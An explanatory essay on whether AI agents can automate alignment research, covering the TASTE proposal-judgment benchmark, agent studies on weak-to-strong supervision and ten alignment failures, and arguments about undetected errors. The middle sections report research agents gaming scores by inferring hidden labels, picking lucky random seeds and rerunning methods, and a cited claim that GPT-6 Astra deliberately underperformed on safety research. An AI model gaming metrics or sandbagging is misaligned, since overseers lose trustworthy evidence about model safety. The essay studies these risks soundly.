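In most fields, an AI system that overrates its own research mainly wastes time and money. Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, so the same mistake there could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

Developers still want to automate alignment research because they worry that it will fall behind. AI models already help build more capable successors, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asks whether they can speed up alignment work too. Human researchers are also scarce. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, says that the field has far more promising directions than people to pursue them.

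Some alignment research has a clear measure of success. For example, a developer can count how often a model agrees with a user's false belief, train the model differently and count again. But nobody can safely release a model that may be dangerous to see whether it does serious harm, so researchers study substitutes, such as honesty tests, small models trained to misbehave, and measurements of a model's internal activity. They then have to judge what the results mean for the real model. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, call such work "fuzzy" because it has no clear criteria for success and reasonable experts may disagree about the answer.

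### Choosing between safety proposals

Baig and colleagues built their TASTE test to measure one kind of fuzzy judgment, choosing between research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 read 93 human-written proposals from a research fellowship at Anthropic and worked out questions that could have led to them. One question was what research would help when defenses against malicious instructions do well on tests but fail against new attacks. The team discarded weak questions and added some of its own, ending with 45. Claude Opus 4.6 then wrote three new proposals for each question, 135 in total. Because one model wrote all of them, a judge's preference for its own work can't affect which of two proposals it picks.

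Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience rated the proposals. Four of them read the proposals for each question, scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and described their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their ratings. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair:

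| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings | 53% | 49% |
| Ratings with strong confidence | 59% | 68% |

Guessing would give 50%. The headline improvement from 53% to 68% combines discussion with the confidence filter, and discussion alone did not help. The filter removed about four-fifths of the comparisons, leaving only 65 after discussion, so even the rise from 59% to 68% could be due to chance.

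In the recorded discussions, the researchers disagreed most often because they had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations (23% of cases). In 21%, they gave different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success. In another 17%, someone had misread the proposal, and in 9%, someone did not know about relevant earlier work.

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and scored the proposals at least two points apart. They used that researcher's preference as the label. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, since one would otherwise have appeared in 40 of 166. This left 92 pairs covering 50 proposals. The two proposals answer different questions in 74 pairs and the same question in 18.

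Baig and colleagues estimate human performance at 77%. For each proposal, they randomly picked a score from one of the two researchers who had rated it but had not talked to the person who supplied the label. They then checked whether the scores put the two proposals in each pair in the same order as the label, excluding ties. This method covers 85 of the 92 pairs but mixes different people's standards. Agreement was 83% when they used only pairs in which a single other researcher had rated both proposals, but just 50 pairs qualified.

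### How the models did on TASTE

Claude Fable 5 did best of the 19 models, at 60%. The other 18 scored within the range expected from guessing, and the lowest got about 41%. These figures are averages over both orders of each pair, and over prompts with and without the question that the proposals answered.

If the labels are noisy, the gap between the best model and the researchers is larger than it looks. By the earlier formula for conference reviewers, 77% agreement means that each researcher is right about 87% of the time. A model that scores 60% against such labels is right about 64% of the time, which makes the gap 23 points instead of 17. The true gap is probably between those two figures, since the filter selected labels that are more reliable than ordinary ratings.

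Even Fable 5's lead over guessing is uncertain. If 19 guessers each judged the 92 pairs, the best would score about 60% on average. Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% with low reasoning effort to 60% with the maximum, and from 46% to 58% when it scored one proposal at a time. These gains are better evidence of skill, because no other model improved with more reasoning in both formats. But both formats used the same pairs, so a larger test would be more convincing than a second format.

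Swapping the order of the proposals moved a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models that were more sensitive to order tended to be less accurate, even though the researchers had averaged the answers from both orders.

Models also gave too much weight to the question behind the proposals. Baig and colleagues had told both the human raters and the models not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question. The models' explanations still relied on the question 42% of the time when both proposals answered the same one, compared with 5% when they answered different ones. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy on the 18 same-question pairs by 17 percentage points, or about three pairs.

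Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs with different questions. If its overall accuracy of 60% came from the same setup, it was right on only about four of the other 18. A model could therefore be fairly good at judging which topic to study but bad at judging competing plans for studying it, though 18 pairs are too few to establish this.

Example judgments helped some models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, but not others, such as Claude Opus 5. The explanations suggest that models often used the examples to work out which techniques a particular researcher liked. Doing so could raise a model's score without improving its judgment of research.

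The comparison between people and models is not quite equal, because the researchers spent about ten minutes per proposal, including a discussion with a colleague, while each model worked alone. Letting several models debate might help, although the researchers' own agreement rose after discussion only where they were confident. The human sample is also small, with ten researchers, some of whom rated proposals outside their specialties. Most importantly, nobody carried out the proposals. The experts' favorites might not turn out well, as in Si and colleagues' follow-up, so a model that reached 77% on TASTE might still choose poor projects.

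The newest models tested, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, all performed close to chance. The published results do not cover Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Replacing judgment with a score

AI agents do much better at alignment research when they can test every idea. Wen and colleagues gave agents a problem called weak-to-strong supervision, a small-scale version of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A weak model, the teacher, labels training examples and makes many mistakes. A stronger model, the student, learns from those labels. The aim is to get the student as close as possible to the accuracy it would reach with correct labels:

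performance gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy).

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and correct labels would bring the student to 80%, a student that reaches 70% has recovered 0.5 of the gap.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings, and recovered 0.97 of the gap within five days. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

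The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On a set of math problems, they noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so they could ignore the teacher. On a coding task, they ran the programs to see which worked. They tried many random seeds (the numbers that set a training run's random choices) and kept the one that scored best. They also inferred some of the hidden labels from changes in their score. Wen and colleagues had tried to make the tasks hard to cheat on but predicted none of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix.

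The main result comes from the chatbot task because cheating was hardest there. Even so, the agents could submit as often as they liked, so some of the 0.97 may reflect luck in choosing among many results. The researchers therefore tried two of the methods on other tasks, allowing changes only to their settings. The best method also worked on math and coding, while the other worked on math but not coding. They also tried a high-scoring method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The gain was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from noise.

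Wen and colleagues argue that when results are measurable, it is "debatable whether we need taste or just diversity". Their experiments partly support this. Agents that started from different broad directions improved faster than agents without assigned directions, which soon converged on a few similar methods. When Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance, progress was much slower, partly because many ideas that sounded principled did not work. Quick experiments exposed these ideas, so the agents did not need to recognize them beforehand. Relying on experiments in this way fails when each one takes months or when no score can reveal that an idea is bad.

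### Ten measured failures

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an earlier agent that reduced failures such as sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports a much broader test, covering ten failures that included sycophancy, deception, made-up claims and leaks of private information. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for better ways to train a small model.

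Each attempt used about 30 minutes of training on one AI chip. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, it calculated the share of the distance to a perfect score that the training had closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score).

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closed 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 20% on another, it would score √(0.8 × 0.2) = 40%, rather than the 50% an ordinary average would give. A method that made no progress on one benchmark would score zero, so an agent could not succeed by improving results on only one.

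The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to larger models, up to 4.7 times the original size.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. Each researcher had published on the relevant failure and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The best AI method beat the best human idea for all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs, while six researchers' ideas closed an average of 20%.

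Chen and colleagues do not consider this a direct comparison, because the people could not test and revise their ideas. The AI result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so the selection error described earlier inflates it. The study shows that many cheap attempts with a good score can beat one careful proposal. An agent's model calls cost about $4 per hour, and the researchers earned $150.

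Chen and colleagues also tested whether human ideas would give the agents a better start. In 30 runs, the agents had to begin by implementing one researcher's idea, which they could then improve or abandon. In 30 others, they chose their own direction. Both groups reached similar scores. Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either. Wen and colleagues did find a benefit from assigned directions, but those were broad areas rather than specific ideas, and Chen and colleagues' agents used a newer model and began with a survey of the literature. All of these agents read human research in that survey, so the result doesn't mean that they could manage without human ideas.

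People also made the most important choice, which was what to measure. For each failure, the agents tended to settle on one familiar approach. For power seeking, 95% of their methods used the same general kind of training. In two more tests, Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that a judge model rated as sufficiently novel. The winning methods scored at least as well on the benchmarks as those from ordinary runs. In a separate audit of the model's behavior in conversation, the more novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. Filtering for novelty can therefore widen the search, but researchers still need another way to tell which unusual ideas are good.

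### What the scores missed

Chen and colleagues tested the model's knowledge, math and ability to follow instructions, and rejected any method that clearly damaged these general abilities. Instruction-following scores fell for the winning method on all ten failures, in five cases by 9.5 to 12 points. Every drop was within the margin of error, so every method passed. The check could reliably catch only drops larger than roughly 11 to 13 points. But ten drops out of ten are unlikely to be chance, so the training probably did some harm that no single check could establish.

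The researchers also searched for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent had rerun the same method hoping to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a winning method. But Claude Opus 4.8 made the final decision about each suspected case, so the count depends partly on the judgment of another copy of the model that did the research.

In a last experiment, Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, designed training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its usual alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 used only about 2,400 training examples, but it spent those 60 hours trying to improve this audit score, so the result may overstate how well the model would behave elsewhere.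 The audit also covered only the ten chosen failures, so it can't detect problems that nobody has thought to measure.

### The case for starting with empirical research

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose 2025 proposals Bowkis and colleagues drew on, divides research by how people can check it. The easiest work to check is work that improves a number, as in the two Anthropic studies. Ordinary empirical science often lacks a single number, but a new experiment can show that an interpretation is wrong, and people have a fairly good record of judging such work. Conceptual research has no such test. It includes describing a danger that does not exist yet, or deciding whether all the available evidence shows that a model is safe enough. People can only think and argue about these questions, and in fields such as philosophy their disagreements can last for centuries.

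Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic because he thinks developers can automate empirical alignment research first. AI systems could run huge numbers of experiments on how to supervise AI work, how to interpret a model's internal activity, and how behavior carries over from tasks people can check to tasks they can't. Developers could then use the results to automate conceptual research. They also need good ways to evaluate AI work in biology and AI development, so they have a commercial reason to solve much of the problem of evaluating it. Carlsmith still thinks the effort could fail, for example because of too little time, data or investment, and he wants developers to be able to slow down.

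One objection is that ordinary science depends on conceptual judgment too. Suppose two experiments measure how fast a chemical leaves the gap between nerve cells, and one consistently gives a figure ten times higher. If one is measuring something else, repeating them won't reveal that, and somebody has to think of the explanation. A person can usually check a flaw that an AI system points out, but can't easily check its claim that nothing is missing. Carlsmith answers that experiments can test an explanation once somebody has proposed it.

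The disagreement is therefore about whether AI systems will notice what is missing without a person's help. The evidence so far is not reassuring, since judge models approved most of the weak plans in SoundnessBench and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied rarely redesigned a study after seeing its flaws.

### The case that errors will go unnoticed

Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, are more worried. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents researches the safety of the next. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely the new model is to be safe. If the estimate is high enough, developers release the model, and it joins the work on its successor.

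Their main concern is fuzzy work on which human judgment is also systematically wrong. An agent that learns from people's approval on such tasks will learn their mistakes, and the same people will then review its research. Their argument doesn't require deliberate sabotage, which is a separate danger. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) says OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra deliberately underperformed on safety research.

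Bowkis and colleagues expect AI mistakes in research to be harder to find than human ones. Training for approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the others. Some errors will be unlike any that people make. For example, an agent running a test might give a file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested. Agents can also produce more research than people have time to read, and later research may rest on arguments that no person can follow.

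The most distinctive part of the argument is that combining studies can produce false confidence if they share an assumption. Suppose ten studies find no danger in a new model, and each would miss a real danger 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.3¹⁰, or about 1 in 170,000. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, which has a 10% chance of being wrong, and none can detect the danger if it is wrong. The chance that all ten miss the danger is then about 10%. Every study could be correct given its assumptions, yet a safety assessment that treated them as independent would be far too confident. Agents that share weights and training data are likely to share such assumptions.

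Scientists normally correct such errors over time. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light traveled through an invisible substance called the aether, but later experiments and theory led physicists to abandon it. A developer may not have time to correct an error about a dangerous model, because the first clear sign of the error could be the harm the model does.

Bowkis and colleagues see two possible remedies, but neither is ready. Developers could train agents on related tasks with known answers, such as predicting the results of honesty tests, and hope the skill carries over to the real task. However, they couldn't measure whether it had if nobody can grade that task. Alternatively, they could break a hard question into smaller ones, or have two AI systems debate it in front of a human judge. Some of the smaller questions would still need difficult judgments, and current methods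 have no good way to combine answers whose errors are related.

### Replies to the warning

People may not trust AI research as much as this argument assumes. If reviewers know that it contains hidden errors, they can give it less weight than equally impressive human work. Thousands of AI papers would then change their minds only a little, and the main harm would be slower progress rather than false confidence. This is plausible, but reviewers would need to know how much less weight to give the research, and a company in a hurry to release a model has a reason to trust the research too much.

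Some fuzzy questions also become easier when researchers turn part of them into a checklist. It is hard to judge whether a model behaves well "in general", but researchers can list the situations that matter, test the model in each and keep adding situations they had overlooked. Engineers test other safety-critical systems this way. The checklist doesn't establish whether the tests are relevant, or whether the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test.

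The successful Anthropic studies do not contradict Bowkis and colleagues. Chen and colleagues chose measurable failures partly because a benchmark would show whether a method worked, and they warn that their results may not apply to research that is hard to supervise. frmsaul likewise proposes giving AI systems tasks with a checkable metric, while people choose the metrics and interpret surprising results. The post also calls for a large benchmark of AI safety research, because each existing one covers only one part of the field.

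### Deciding what to delegate

Whether to rely on an AI system's judgment depends on whether anything besides that judgment can check the result, and on what a mistake would cost if nobody noticed it:

| | An undetected error costs little | An undetected error costs a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **A reliable check exists** | Let the system choose and run the work. Example: reducing a measured failure in a small test model | Let the system do the work, then repeat the check on new data and have a person approve it. Example: changing how a company trains its main model |
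| **No reliable check exists** | Let the system choose, but audit a sample of its choices. Example: deciding which short exploratory studies to run first | Have people decide, and use the system to find evidence and objections. Example: judging whether a new model is safe to release |

A developer could apply the table as follows:

1. Write down the exact decision and what would happen if it were wrong and nobody noticed for six months. A bad choice of experiment may waste a day, while a bad measure of honesty could mislead every study that uses it.
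2. Name the check. It could be a hidden test, a rerun of the experiment or a proof checker. Approval by another copy of the researcher model does not count.
3. Test the check by giving it work with known flaws. If it misses many of them, treat the decision as one without a reliable check.
4. Keep one final test away from the agents, and use it only on the method they finally select. If the agents can see its results and try again, it is no longer a final test.
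5. For each major conclusion, list the assumptions, datasets and models that its evidence shares. Count studies that would all fail together as one piece of evidence.
6. Review the decision whenever the model, the prompt or the research topic changes.

The consequences of an error can change during a project. An AI system might safely choose among 50 half-hour experiments, but the same ranking deserves more scrutiny if the top choice will use a month of computing time or become part of a safety assessment.

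### Auditing approvals and rejections

An audit shows how often the system's judgments are wrong. The auditor mixes a random sample of approved ideas with a random sample of rejected ones and removes the scores and explanations, so that experts can judge each idea without knowing what the system decided. At least two experts should read each idea independently and state their confidence before they discuss it, since TASTE showed that experts agree little when their opinions are weakly held.

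Suppose a system has approved 400 ideas and rejected 1,600. Experts examine 50 of the approved ideas and find serious flaws in 10, or 20%. Another random sample would probably give a different number, so the developer needs a range. The Wilson formula for a 95% confidence interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n),

where p is the share with flaws (0.2), n is the sample size (50) and z is 1.96. The result is roughly 11% to 33%. Between about 45 and 132 of the 400 approved ideas may therefore be flawed. If the developer can tolerate only 10%, the system has failed the audit. If the limit is 25%, the audit is inconclusive. Checking 200 ideas and finding 40 flawed would narrow the range to about 15–26%.

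The rejected sample can also show how many good ideas the system threw away, which an audit of approvals alone would miss. Suppose 3 of 50 sampled rejections, or 6%, turn out to be good. At that rate, about 96 of the 1,600 rejected ideas are good. Since the system approved about 320 good ideas, it rejected roughly 23% of all the good ones. This estimate is rough, because the interval for the 6% runs from about 2% to 16%.

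Experts overlook flaws too, and the auditor can measure how often by adding ideas with known flaws to the batch. If the experts catch 80% of those and rarely reject a sound idea by mistake, the estimated share of flawed approvals rises from 20% to about 20% ÷ 0.8 = 25%. Where possible, the developer should also carry out a few randomly chosen ideas from both groups to see which succeed.

Even if the experts audit 50 approved ideas and find no flaws, the true share of flawed ideas could still be as high as about 7%, by the same formula. That may be good enough for choosing cheap experiments, but not for a decision where a single undetected error could cause a catastrophe.
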